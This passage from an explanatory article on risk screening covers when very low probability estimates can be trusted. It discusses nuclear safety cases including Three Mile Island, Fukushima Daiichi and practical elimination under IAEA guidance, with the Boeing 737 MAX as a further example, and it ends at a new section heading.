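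They also treat an argument as sound only if its theory is adequate, the model built on that theory is adequate, and the calculations are correct. If the chances of these conditions failing are 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000, the argument has about a 1 in 480 chance of being unsound.

The probability of the event if the argument is wrong is the hardest number to estimate. One way to estimate it is from experience with comparable hazards. If an argument that a river cannot flood a site is wrong, the river may flood it about as often as rivers flood similar sites. But a tsunami in the middle of a continent is extremely unlikely even if the argument that it cannot happen contains a mistake.

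The formula is also useful after an accident. The physicist Weinberg, in *Science and Its Limits*, suggested that the law might treat very large reactor accidents as acts of God if a PRA had put their probability below, say, one in a billion per year. Congress would then be responsible for compensation above a set amount. But if the event in the worked example happened, there would be a 99.9% chance that the argument had been unsound. Weinberg's rule would therefore tend to classify mistakes in the analysis as acts of God.

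### Scenarios without a number

Some events have no estimate to correct because nobody can estimate their frequency, and a cutoff makes no provision for them. If analysts leave such an event out, it adds nothing to the total, as if it were impossible.

The Reactor Safety Study's omission of sabotage is the clearest example. Lewis and colleagues agreed with that decision because nobody could estimate the probability of sabotage with any confidence. They still considered it important, and thought plants might need a different design and location in countries where conventional war was possible. The omission does harm when someone compares the total risk estimate with a limit as if the estimate covered every way a reactor can fail.

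Analysts also miss design errors because they work out how often a system fails from records of how often its parts fail, and a mistake in the design may never have shown up in those records. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in a fairly low wind because the wind made it twist. Manufacturing faults can also make identical parts fail together. At the Kahl reactor in Germany, all the new relays in the emergency shutdown circuit had the same defect because their plastic coating had not cured properly.

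Organisational failures are harder still to model. *Empires built on sand* (Downer and Ramana, 2020) describes a dispute over the AP1000, whose outer building has openings that let in air to cool the steel containment vessel in an emergency. Arnold Gundersen, a former industry executive, argued that the openings would expose the steel to moisture and let radioactive material out if the vessel leaked. Westinghouse and the NRC replied that inspectors would find any corrosion in time. Gundersen cited plants where inspectors had missed it, including Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, where corrosion had gone through the metal before anyone found it in 2009. The safety of the design therefore depends partly on how careful inspectors are over decades.

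Downer and Ramana argue that such judgments make extreme claims about reactor safety untenable. Engineers can count how often a car fails to start, but no reactor design will run long enough to confirm a failure rate of one in a million per year. They have to infer the rate from tests and models, and a small error in either can matter at such low frequencies. Designers and risk analysts also rely on the same knowledge, so a gap in it may cause a weakness in the reactor as well as an error in the estimate.

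The AP1000 core melt frequency that they quote, 4.2 in 10 million per year, is close to the share that Fiely and colleagues attribute to internal failures. Their total, which includes earthquakes, fires and floods, is about five times higher, so a reader could easily mistake the quoted figure for the whole risk.

Their conclusion goes too far if it means the analyses are worthless. They say the Lewis review reached very similar conclusions, but the review called the method sound and urged the NRC to use it more. The Reactor Safety Study had found that small leaks and human errors contributed significantly to the risk, and the reviewers complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this. An estimate can be good enough to rank dangers even if it is too uncertain to show that their total is below a cutoff.

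On scenarios that nobody has imagined, Lewis and colleagues wrote that an analysis cannot be complete in a mathematical sense. They thought the important question was whether analysts could show, with reasonable assurance, that they had omitted only small contributions. The panel was divided on whether analysts could do so. Some members reasoned that reactors had by then run for several hundred reactor-years, long enough for warning signs of any major unknown type of accident to begin to appear. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could have that confidence about such a complex plant.

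Operating experience sets only a loose limit on how often accidents that analysts have missed could happen. If core melts happened on average once in 100 reactor-years, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 300 reactor-years. Showing with the same confidence that the frequency is below one in 10 million reactor-years would take 30 million reactor-years without a core melt.

For areas with poor data, the panel advised stating the limits of knowledge "without pressure to quantify (other than bounding) that which is unquantifiable". In screening, analysts would then need a physical argument or a defensible upper bound to drop a hazard, and could never drop it because a number was missing. An agency could also limit numerical cutoffs to cases where the knowledge behind the probability is strong. Critics discussed this repair in their reply to Aven and Seif.

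### When bounds, margins and layers help

Engineers usually allow for error by adding caution to the calculation or the design. Bounding assumptions, the cautious inputs to screening estimates, work well when the parameters are uncertain, especially if physics sets the bound. They work much less well when the model is wrong. Ord and colleagues give the example of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. The designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb produced 15 because their model left out the contribution of the lithium-7 in the fuel.

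Analysts also need to know which assumptions are cautious. Westinghouse could not complete one of the agreed strength tests on the wall sections of the AP1000's outer building, so it used computer models with cautious values. John Ma, an NRC structural engineer, formally objected that nobody could define a cautious value without understanding how the structure behaved, which the test should have shown. The NRC approved the design, relying on tests of similar structures.

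For natural hazards, designers often choose a maximum event based on historical records. Lin warns that a worse one may follow, but designers cannot assume an unlimited event because nobody could afford to build a plant to withstand it.

A *safety margin* is strength beyond what the design requires. It helps if an event is of the expected kind but somewhat larger than expected. For example, a wall built half a metre above the highest predicted flood protects against a small error in the prediction, but not against water entering through a drain.

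*Defence in depth* means several layers of protection, each able to limit the harm if others fail. It is the best protection against scenarios nobody imagined, because a containment building can hold in radioactive material whatever caused the release. But the layers must not fail together. Lewis and colleagues contrast a Boeing 747 with a DC-10. The 747 hit the runway lights at San Francisco and lost two of its three hydraulic systems, but landed safely because the third was far enough from the others. On the DC-10, a baggage door failed and buckled the structure along which the hydraulic lines ran.

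Layers of protection also help against sabotage, since thick walls and heavy shielding make a plant harder to damage. The Reactor Safety Study cited analyses making this point and concluded that the worst sabotage should do no more harm than the worst accidents. However, intruders can plan to disable several layers at once, so the chance of several layers failing together by accident is a poor guide to how well they would stop intruders.

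### Would anything pass?

If every argument might be wrong, it can seem that nobody could ever dismiss a risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers a general version of this objection, that if tiny probabilities matter, a large enough alleged disaster could justify prohibiting almost anything. Ord and colleagues answer with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world, but no plausible mechanism links the drop to that outcome, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause it, and the two risks cancel out.

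This answer applies only to fanciful hazards. An aircraft crash can damage a reactor, and the only argument for ignoring it is that crashes are rare, so the chance of error in estimating their frequency still matters.

For such hazards, a second argument can reduce the doubt. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is one in a million. If the event would have a probability of 1 in 1,000 in that case, the doubt adds only one in a billion to the estimate. But if both arguments use the same flood records, and those records have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being badly wrong, the doubt adds about one in 10 million, a hundred times more and enough by itself to reach the NRC's cutoff.

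The correction is worth making only where the possible harm is large. An agency can keep using simple estimates for small hazards and apply the formula only to the few that could kill a great many people.

A very low probability can also be well supported. Lottery operators can rely on odds far below one in a million because they understand the draw and can inspect the equipment. Analysts can get some of the same support by testing a model against smaller, more frequent events or by having one team defend an estimate while another tries to show that the danger is real.

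The chance that the argument is unsound, and the probability of the event if it is, are usually guesses, so the formula is more useful for setting a standard than for correcting an estimate. Suppose the cutoff is one in 10 million and the event would have a probability of 1 in 1,000 if the argument were unsound. For the event to be screened out, the argument must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsound, and a reviewer can ask whether anyone has checked it well enough to justify that figure. The formula itself might also be the wrong approach, but Ord and colleagues calculate that even somebody who is 90% sure it is wrong should raise an estimate of one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

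### Questions for a reviewer

1. Which hazards does the estimate include, and which did the analysts omit because they had no number for them?
2. Does the stated range cover only the inputs, or also other models that fit the evidence?
3. How likely is the argument to be unsound, and how often would the event then occur? Is the product of the two well below the cutoff?
4. If a second argument supports the claim, does it use different data, software and people?
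5. How do the analysts know that their bounding assumptions err on the safe side?
6. Could a single design error, manufacturing fault, intruder or bad maintenance practice defeat several protections at once?
7. Has anyone tested the model against smaller events that happen often enough to count?
8. Who tried to prove the claim wrong, and did they have a stake in the answer?
9. If the claim is wrong, how many people could die, and what would still protect them?

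## When events judged incredible happened

An accident sometimes shows that a screening argument was wrong even though it had passed every review. Reactor cores melted at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, in accidents of a kind that regulators or operators had set aside as too improbable. Before both accidents, someone already had information that gave reason to reconsider that judgment.

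### Three Mile Island

In 1971, the AEC proposed leaving Class 9 accidents, the most severe kind, out of environmental reviews. It reasoned that conservative design, quality assurance and several layers of protection kept them "sufficiently remote in probability". One objection listed in NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant Accident Considerations Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (1980) was that the AEC had given no analysis to support this claim. The AEC never finalized the proposal, but nearly every review over the next eight years relied on it.

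Later reviews also cited the Reactor Safety Study, but the NRC conceded that a study finished in 1975 could not have been the basis for a conclusion reached in 1971. The study's finding that these accidents dominated the total risk was also a reason to include them. NRC staff discussed them in a few unusual cases, such as a proposal for floating power stations, where a molten core could fall into the water. The staff thought a meltdown there was about as likely as on land but could do more harm. That reasoning, which weighs consequences as well as probability, applies to any reactor.

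On 26 December 1978, the D.C. Circuit held that the NRC need not consider Class 9 accidents because they were extremely improbable (summarised in Environmental Law Reporter's *Hodder v. NRC*, 1978).

Three months later, on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened but then failed to close. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. They misread the water level and cut back the emergency cooling, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. About half the core melted. The containment held, and little radioactive material reached the public.

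Each step in the Three Mile Island accident had a precedent. Relief valves of the kind involved had failed on 11 earlier occasions, nine times by sticking open. In September 1977 one stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators also cut back the emergency cooling. The fuel survived because the reactor was running at 9% power and the operators found the leak after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues in early 1978 that the same mistake at higher power could uncover the core, but the warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

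Covering Class 9 accidents in the environmental reviews would probably not have prevented the Three Mile Island accident, because those reviews did not examine valves or training. But since the reviews excluded Class 9 accidents, people living near reactors could learn almost nothing from the public documents about the accidents that could hurt them most.

In June 1980 the NRC withdrew the scheme and required reviews to cover accidents that melt the core, giving about equal attention to the probability of a release and to its consequences. The change was partly a response to Three Mile Island. In *Accident Considerations Under NEPA*, Denton told the commissioners that the policy also answered an order they had issued in the case of the floating power stations.

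The new policy applied only to reviews that staff had not yet finished. The NRC added that the change did not imply any lack of confidence in its earlier conclusions. Commissioners Gilinsky and Bradford objected that this was inconsistent with an even-handed reappraisal of a position that had been wrong. They had a point, since the NRC had given up the reason for its earlier conclusions and needed to find another reason or check them again.

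### The wave at Fukushima Daiichi

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owns the Fukushima Daiichi plant on the north-east coast of Japan. According to *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 2015, the plant's original design assumed a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height that a wave from the 1960 Chilean earthquake had reached at a nearby port. There were no records of a large tsunami at the site or of large earthquakes directly offshore, and the designers took this lack of records as support for the figure.

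Engineers elsewhere commonly allowed for short earthquake records by increasing the magnitude of the largest known earthquake and assuming that it struck at the closest possible point. The designers of Fukushima Daiichi Units 1 and 2 did not. Earthquakes of about magnitude 9 had struck Chile in 1960 and Alaska in 1964, and both places have geology similar to Japan's, but Japanese scientists did not consider one credible off Fukushima.

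The estimates changed several times. The table combines the IAEA's account with TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources* (2011).

| Date | Basis of the estimate | Height in metres | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–72 | Wave from Chile in 1960 | 3.1 | Original design |
| 2002 | Method of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | 5.4–5.7 | TEPCO raised pumps and made some buildings watertight |
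| 2008 | Government earthquake assessment of 2002 | Up to 15.7 | TEPCO asked for further study |
| 2009 | Civil engineers' method with newer seabed and tide data | 5.4–6.1 | TEPCO raised the motors of cooling pumps |
| 11 March 2011 | Actual wave | About 15 | |

The civil engineers based their method on historical earthquakes, so they assumed that no earthquake would start in the part of the Japan Trench off Fukushima. In July 2002, however, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion estimated a 20% chance that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 would occur somewhere along the trench within 30 years, according to the Japanese failure-research society 失敗学会.

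In 2008 TEPCO calculated that such an earthquake off Fukushima would cause a tsunami about 10 metres high near the shore, which would reach a height of 15.7 metres on land. Accounts of the calculation differ because it produced these two heights. The ground around Units 1 to 4 was 10 metres above sea level, so the water would flood the main buildings.

TEPCO later said it had treated the result as hypothetical because the civil engineers' method included no tsunami from the trench off Fukushima, and because nobody had yet settled on a model of the earthquake that would cause one. The first reason is circular, because the government's assessment had challenged that omission. The second was true, but uncertainty about the model is a reason to keep a hazard in the analysis. TEPCO asked the civil engineers to review the question, and they were still working on it in March 2011. TEPCO took no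 interim precautions, and the regulator required none.

In 2008 TEPCO received a draft paper on the Jogan tsunami, which struck the coast to the north in 869, and then searched for sand the wave might have left. It found none in the south of Fukushima Prefecture and told the regulator so in March 2011. A lack of sand in some places is weak evidence that no large wave ever reached them.

#### How rare was it?

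A 20% chance in 30 years is about 1 in 135 per year for the whole trench. If the earthquake were equally likely in each of four stretches, the figure for the stretch off Fukushima would be about 1 in 540 per year. If only one in ten such earthquakes sent water over the site, the frequency of flooding would be 1 in 5,400 per year, almost twice the 1 in 10,000 at which British rules would put a natural hazard in the design basis.

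The slides *Learnings from Fukushima Dai-ichi Accident* (Omoto, 2016) give a much lower estimate from a 2006 study, 1 in 100,000 per year for a 10-metre tsunami. Even this estimate would not have justified screening the hazard out, because a wave that floods the generators and switchgear makes core damage nearly certain. The core damage frequency would therefore also be about 1 in 100,000 per year, ten times EPRI's cutoff.

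The decision to study further looks worse when the cost of waiting is included. At 1 in 5,400 per year, the chance of a flood in three years is about 1 in 1,800. A Japanese court later put the damage to TEPCO at 13.3 trillion yen, which makes the expected loss over three years about 7 billion yen, or some $50 million. Precautions that cost less, such as watertight doors or a spare generator on higher ground, would have been worth buying during the study if they were likely to work.

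#### What the exclusion cost

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 had a magnitude of 9.0. It shook the reactors harder than their designers had expected, but they had left large margins, and the IAEA found no sign that the shaking damaged the main safety features. The designers had left no comparable margin against flooding. The tsunami disabled most of the electrical supply, which knocked out several layers of protection at once, and three cores melted.

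The exclusion also affected training. TEPCO's guidelines for severe accidents did not cover a loss of power at several reactors at once. At Unit 1 the operators had no procedure for running one of the cooling systems by hand, and about three hours passed before they first tried to restart it. The government Investigation Committee's *Wrap-up and Recommendations* also described preparations for tsunamis and severe accidents as insufficient.

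There had been warnings at other plants. A storm surge flooded two reactors at Le Blayais in France in 1999, the Indian Ocean tsunami flooded pumps at Madras in India in 2004, and an earthquake broke a pipe and flooded a reactor building at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, another TEPCO plant, in 2007.

### Was the wave foreseeable?

Japanese courts have disagreed about whether the state was liable for the Fukushima accident. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled, with one judge dissenting, that it was not liable to victims in four class actions, according to the anti-nuclear group CNIC's *News Watch*. The majority reasoned that the earthquake was so much larger than predicted that a sea wall built to the 2008 calculation would probably not have prevented the accident.

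A month later the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO 13.3 trillion yen, after shareholders sued on the company's behalf. It found that they could have prevented the disaster by taking due care. The criminal courts, however, acquitted former executives. The Standard's *Tokyo court upholds not guilty verdict for ex Tepco execs* reports that an appeal court upheld the acquittals, in conflict with the civil judgment. The Supreme Court made the acquittals final in March 2025.

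On 6 June 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned the 13.3 trillion yen award, worth $92 billion according to AFP's *Japan court rejects $92 bn damages verdict against Fukushima operator ex-bosses* (2025). JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) reports that the judges held the tsunami was not foreseeable. The judges thought the information then available gave the executives no sense of urgency. The shareholders planned to appeal. Their lawyer, Hiroyuki Kawai, complained in IMPO's *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster* that the ruling would excuse any negligence, because nobody can yet predict earthquakes and tsunamis.

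The rulings contradict each other less than they seem to, because the courts were answering different questions. A criminal court needs proof of guilt, and the Supreme Court's ruling about the state depended on whether precautions would have worked. A screening analyst needs strong evidence that a hazard is rare before dropping it, even if the evidence of danger is too weak for a court to blame somebody for not acting. The hazard could therefore belong in the analysis even if the executives were innocent.

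In the commentary *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, Yoichiro Hamabe asks how much liability directors should bear for "extremely unlikely but extremely damaging accidents". The government's assessment suggests that the Fukushima accident was not extremely unlikely.

### Core melts counted and predicted

By March 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. The observed rate of core melts depends on which accidents count as core melts.

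| What counts | Number | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Major accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl (1986), Fukushima | 3 | 1 in 4,800 |
| Reactors that melted in those accidents | 5 | 1 in 2,900 |
| The same, plus small partial melts at Fermi 1 in Michigan (1966) and Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980) | 8 | 1 in 1,800 |

The Reactor Safety Study had put the frequency at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. At that rate the expected number of major accidents by 2011 was 0.7, and the chance of three or more was about 4%. If the average had been 1 in 100,000, the chance would have been about 1 in 2,200. At 1 in 10,000 it would have been 18%, so the record is compatible with that figure. (The test counts accidents instead of reactors because one wave caused all three melts at Fukushima.)

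With only three accidents, the 95% range for the underlying rate is wide, from about 1 in 23,000 to 1 in 1,700. Many assessments also left out floods, earthquakes or other hazards, so their figures did not cover every way a core could melt.

Analysts disagree about whether to pool all these reactors. Those against pooling point out that Chernobyl had an unstable design and no containment building, and that owners of other plants correct the weakness that each accident reveals. They conclude that a rate based on old reactors would overstate the danger from new ones. Those in favour reply that new designs have not run long enough to be judged separately. The AP1000 has run for only about 40 reactor-years, far too few to test a claimed core damage frequency of 2.2 in a million. They add that the three accidents had different causes, so fixing the cause of the last one may do little to prevent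 the next.

A reasonable test for excluding a reactor from the record is whether an analyst would have excluded it before its accident. Chernobyl meets this test because engineers already knew that it lacked a containment building. Fukushima does not, because its reactors were an American design that utilities in the United States were also running. If water-cooled reactors of the Western type account for 11,000 of the reactor-years, two accidents give a rate of 1 in 5,500 reactor-years, only slightly lower than the pooled rate.

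No core has melted since 2011, over roughly 6,000 further reactor-years. That is encouraging but weak evidence of improvement, because at the old rate of one accident per 4,800 reactor-years there was a 29% chance of no accident in that period.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft designers can underestimate a hazard by putting it in the wrong class. Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that could automatically push the nose down based on a single sensor, which measured the angle of the wing to the airflow. Its engineers classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major" because they assumed pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. If they had classed it as catastrophic, they would have had to make it 10,000 times rarer and ensure that no single fault could cause it.

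Boeing had reason to doubt the assumption, because one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator test and judged the result catastrophic. The company later gave the software about four times as much control over the tail but kept the classification. Faulty sensor readings led to the crashes of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, which together killed 346 people.

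After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the uncorrected design might cause about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. It let the aeroplanes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. TEPCO had made a similar choice in 2008, though the FAA also had evidence from an accident.

### The excluded events that never happened

Accounts of disasters are a biased sample of screening decisions. Analysts have also dismissed thousands of possible meteorite strikes, explosions and aircraft crashes that never caused harm, and those decisions are rarely written about. One accident in an excluded category does not show that the cutoff was wrong, because low-probability events are expected to happen occasionally.

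If analysts at every reactor had screened out 50 hazards, each with a core damage frequency of one in 10 million per year, the expected number of core melts from all of them over 14,500 reactor-years would be 0.07, which is an upper limit. A single core melt from a properly screened hazard would therefore be mildly surprising, and two would be strong evidence that the estimates were wrong.

Neither reactor accident was a case of this kind. The AEC had no estimate for Class 9 accidents, and the government's assessment implied a frequency for the Fukushima wave far above any cutoff. These accidents are good evidence against calling an event incredible without an estimate or on the basis of a short historical record. They are much weaker evidence against a cutoff of one in 10 million applied to a careful calculation.

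The worldwide rate of core melts avoids the bias because it includes all the years in which nothing happened. Near misses avoid it too, because they are more common than accidents and an agency can collect them systematically. Since 1979 the NRC has reviewed operating events and estimated how close each came to core damage. Without such a programme, people can forget near misses as easily as the hazards that never materialised, which makes a cutoff look safer than it is.

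### When to reopen a decision

New data about a hazard should reopen the decision to screen it out, even if experts dispute the data. Analysts can recalculate the frequency, weighting the new figure by how well it is supported rather than accepting the worst estimate, and check whether the result is still below the cutoff. If it is not, the operator needs a deadline for further study and interim protection until then. The IAEA likewise recommended prompt corrective or compensatory measures when knowledge advances.

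Near misses at other plants should also count as evidence of how likely an accident is. The three floodings that preceded Fukushima occurred within 12 years, in which the world's reactors ran for about 5,000 reactor-years. That is about one flooding per 1,700 reactor-years, often enough that any coastal plant should check whether water could reach its generators. An operator that dismisses a single incident abroad because the plants differ should have to explain why the differences matter.

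A design change can also make possible an accident that the original analysts had no reason to include. Environmental Law Reporter (1987) describes a ruling about the Diablo Canyon plant in California, where the owner wanted to store used fuel in new free-standing racks. The court held that the racks could allow a new kind of accident in an earthquake, one not considered in the original licence. Boeing's decision to let its software make larger movements called for the same kind of review.

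Some changes happen too slowly to attract attention, so the IAEA also wants periodic reassessment. Japan did not require this before 2011. The reviews are easier if analysts write down, when they drop a hazard, what would change their minds. In the worked example of the plant under an airway, the estimate would reach the cutoff if airliner traffic rose from 400 to about 1,000 flights a day. With that figure on file, someone who had never seen the calculation would know when to repeat it.

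## Designing for events below the cutoff

Reopening a screening decision helps only if somebody notices the new evidence in time. Since Fukushima, regulators have also asked designers to prepare for some accidents that are still outside the design basis. New plants need equipment for some of these accidents, including a melted core. If no reasonable equipment could contain an accident, the designer has to show why it will not happen.

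### Design extension conditions

A *design extension condition* is an accident outside the design basis that designers must still plan for. The IAEA added the category to its design standard in 2012. Its 2024 guide, *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination*, divides these accidents into those in which the fuel stays largely intact and those in which the core melts. A station blackout, in which the plant loses both the grid and its emergency generators, belongs to the first group if cooling is restored in time.

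Designers may analyse these accidents less strictly than those in the design basis, using realistic assumptions instead of conservative ones, and may put the equipment in a lower safety class. According to Modro, Bajs and Lyubarski in *Defence in Depth and Practical Elimination of Early and Large Releases*, the equipment needs no duplicate in case it fails, but it must be able to work in severe accident conditions. Any evacuation or other protective measure must be limited in area and duration, and the authorities must have time to carry it out.

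The IAEA standard requires designers to assume that the core melts, and to protect the containment against the melt, even if they have made one very unlikely. Suppose a plant's core damage frequency is 1 in a million per year. A designer who applied a cutoff at that level could leave melts out of the containment design. If the containment is designed for a melt and holds in 99 of 100 melts, the frequency of a large release is 1 in 100 million per year. Even if the core damage estimate were ten times too low, the frequency of a large release would be 1 in 10 million per year.

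### Cliff edges and portable equipment

A plant can pass every design basis test and still be close to a cliff edge, where a slightly worse event does far more damage. The IAEA recommends that designers vary the assumptions in their analysis to check that the margin is adequate.

Designers cannot always estimate the frequency of natural hazards with enough confidence to choose a design level from it. When they can't, they should add a margin to the design level instead of looking for the event that matches a given frequency. If the design flood is 6 metres, for example, they might examine what happens at 8 metres. The size of the margin is a judgment, but it does not depend on a made-up probability.

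In case a hazard exceeds even that margin, new plants must have connections for portable equipment that can restore power, cool the containment and add water to the spent fuel pool. The IAEA introduced these requirements because of Fukushima. Crews must connect the equipment within the *coping time*, which is how long the plant can manage before it loses a safety function. If batteries keep the cooling system running for eight hours and a crew needs four hours to connect a generator, the crew has four hours to spare, so debris that blocks the road for five hours would make the generator too late.

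The IAEA wants operators to time the work in drills, consider storing portable equipment away from the reactors, and keep enough of it for a disaster that hits every reactor on the site. Fixed equipment should cover the first hours.

### Practical elimination

Some accidents, such as a burst reactor vessel, are too severe for any reasonable equipment to contain. The IAEA requires designers to *practically eliminate* them, which means showing that they are either physically impossible or, with high confidence, extremely unlikely. The requirement applies only to accident sequences that could cause an early or a large release of radioactive material. A release is early if protective measures such as evacuation are unlikely to be fully effective in time. It is large if measures limited in area and duration would not be enough to protect people.

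The reference article *Practical Elimination* traces the term to the 1993 safety objectives for future pressurised water reactors, which French and German experts were developing together. The IAEA also dates it to the early 1990s. Modro and colleagues report that an IAEA advisory group used the idea in 1999. A 2004 guide listed accidents to which it should apply, and practical elimination became a requirement in 2012.

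Analysts who screen hazards usually start from frequency and drop those that are rare enough. Designers who use practical elimination start with the accidents that would cause the worst releases, and the IAEA warns them not to overlook any of these just because it is unlikely.

### How designers make the case

Designers start by searching for dangerous sequences in two ways. They list the physical phenomena that could defeat the containment, such as an explosion, and work out what would cause each one. They also work out how each sequence that could lead to a severe accident might affect the containment. The search has to cover shutdown and refuelling, when the containment may be open, and every building that holds nuclear fuel.

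The IAEA groups the results into five types:

| Type | Examples |
|---|---|
| Sudden core damage that soon breaks the containment | Burst reactor vessel; runaway rise in power |
| Early containment failure | Steam explosion; hydrogen explosion; molten core sprayed out at high pressure |
| Late containment failure | Molten core eating through the concrete floor; long loss of containment cooling |
| Release that bypasses the containment | Leak through a connected pipe; hatch open during shutdown |
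| Severe fuel damage in the spent fuel pool | Loss of the water covering the fuel |

Some of these accidents can be contained. For instance, if cooling equipment can prevent a late containment failure, the designer may treat that accident as a design extension condition, but must then show that the equipment is effective and reliable.

The designer next chooses safety measures and records the reasons for preferring them to the alternatives. A measure can have drawbacks. For example, opening valves to lower the pressure before the molten core breaks through the vessel prevents the core from spraying into the containment, but an automatic system could open the valves by mistake during normal operation. Many pressurised water reactors therefore leave this to the operators, who have time to act. The designer then has to study whether operators would have the right information and training, and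 whether they could open the valves during an accident.

The IAEA prefers proof that an accident is physically impossible. Such proof cannot rely on operators or on active equipment such as pumps, so it is possible only in a few cases. In a pressurised heavy water reactor, for example, overheated pressure tubes would fail and release the pressure before much of the core could melt, so a melt at high pressure cannot happen. Otherwise, designers must show that the accident is extremely unlikely by combining engineering analysis, tests and probabilities. The safety report must include the whole argument.

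### What a low probability does not excuse

Paragraph 4.35 of the guide states that meeting a probability target does not by itself justify leaving out further safety measures. If the target is 1 in 10 million per year and the estimate is 1 in 50 million, a designer should still add another measure if it is reasonably practicable. This requirement is the clearest difference between practical elimination and an ordinary cutoff.

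Under paragraph 4.38, designers who rely on probabilities must add up the contributions of all the sequences and compare the sum with any target for early or large releases. But the rule applies only if the designer, operator or regulator has adopted a target, and the IAEA does not set one.

Paragraph 4.7 says that practical elimination does not remove the need for emergency planning. Modro and colleagues wrote in 2017 that designers' ability to demonstrate practical elimination was too limited to justify dropping this last layer of protection. Emergency plans are also needed in case the designer's argument is wrong.

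### A reactor vessel that must not burst

If a reactor vessel burst, nothing would hold cooling water around the core, and flying fragments or a pressure wave could break the containment. Safety systems cannot cope with this, so the safety case depends entirely on making the vessel well and looking after it.

The IAEA lists what the designer has to show. The vessel's steel must be suitable, have as few defects as possible, and tolerate those that remain. Engineers must understand how defects grow. Operators must limit the stresses that weaken the vessel, such as those from sudden cooling under pressure, and be able to detect leaks. Regular inspections must check for damage, and samples or other checks must confirm that the steel keeps its strength as it ages.

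Operating experience cannot prove that the failure of a reactor pressure vessel is rare enough to fall below the cutoff. No pressure vessel at a commercial power reactor has ever burst, but even if all of the world's roughly 20,000 reactor-years counted, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1 in 7,000 per reactor-year. The IAEA therefore suggests supplementing the engineering case with *probabilistic fracture mechanics*. Analysts estimate the toughness of the steel, the size of possible cracks and the stresses on them, then calculate how often a crack would grow until the vessel failed, though the result is no more reliable than their information about the cracks.

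In 2012, Belgium had to re-examine the case for treating reactor vessel failure as incredible, after inspectors found thousands of flaws in the steel of the Doel 3 vessel. Hydrogen had most likely caused them when the vessel was forged in the 1970s, and earlier inspections, which concentrated on the welds, had missed them. The regulator allowed the reactor to restart in 2015 after the owner argued from tests and calculations that the vessel was strong enough. The vessel never failed, but the original case had relied partly on its having very few defects. Once that proved wrong, its safety depended on how well the steel tolerated them.

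### Hydrogen in the containment

Hydrogen explosions differ from vessel failure because designers can do several things to prevent them. When fuel overheats, the zirconium metal around it reacts with steam and gives off hydrogen. Suppose 20 tonnes of zirconium react completely. They would produce about 880 kilograms of hydrogen, or 10,700 cubic metres at room temperature. In a large containment with 70,000 cubic metres of air, the share of hydrogen would be:

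10,700 / (70,000 + 10,700) = about 13%

Hydrogen can burn in air at a concentration of about 4%, and American rules for new water-cooled reactors require designers to keep the average concentration below 10%. Large pressurised water reactors now commonly use *passive recombiners*, devices that combine hydrogen and oxygen into water without a power supply. If these removed half the hydrogen in the example, its concentration would fall to about 7%.

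That average could hide a dangerous pocket of gas, so the IAEA wants analysis and tests of how gases mix inside the building. Steam dilutes the hydrogen and makes an explosion less likely, but the danger rises when the steam condenses, which can happen when operators cool the containment. A molten core that reaches concrete produces carbon monoxide, which also burns. Designers can reduce the amount of carbon monoxide by using concrete with little limestone, or by installing a *core catcher*, a structure that holds and cools the melt.

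Dilution does not work in the small containments of many boiling water reactors. If only 10 tonnes of zirconium reacted in a volume of 8,000 cubic metres, hydrogen would make up about 40% of the gas. Operators fill these containments with nitrogen instead, so there is too little oxygen for an explosion. At Fukushima, hydrogen escaped from nitrogen-filled containments and exploded in the buildings around them. A designer who considers only the containment can therefore show that an explosion there is impossible and still overlook the risk of one in the surrounding building.

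### Europe's objective

The European Union's nuclear safety directive, as amended in 2014, requires countries to ensure that plants first licensed for construction after August 2014 are designed to avoid early and large releases. For older plants, this objective must guide reasonably practicable improvements.

The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA), whose objectives influenced the directive, had already taken a position on practical elimination in *Safety of new NPP designs* (2013). Its *Practical Elimination Applied to New NPP designs* (2019) explains how to use the idea to meet the directive's objective. It distinguishes accidents in which the initial event quickly breaks the containment, severe accidents that break it early, and severe accidents that break it late. Every member country applies practical elimination to the accidents with early failure, but only some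 apply it to late failure.

For older plants, much depends on what "reasonably practicable" means. According to WENRA, following recognised good practice is often enough, but operators must sometimes also look for further ways to reduce risk. The IAEA notes that installing a core catcher in an existing reactor may be difficult, and that portable equipment is sometimes the only reasonable improvement.

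Joint Project, a network of European non-governmental organisations and research institutes critical of nuclear power, wants regulators to apply the definition of practical elimination strictly to old plants as well, especially before extending their lives. It also argues, and the IAEA agrees, that meeting a general probability cutoff cannot establish practical elimination. Applying the definition strictly to old plants would force many of them to close. That may be right for a plant with a serious weakness, but it would also rule out cheaper improvements at other plants.

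### The American rule and the vote of 2019

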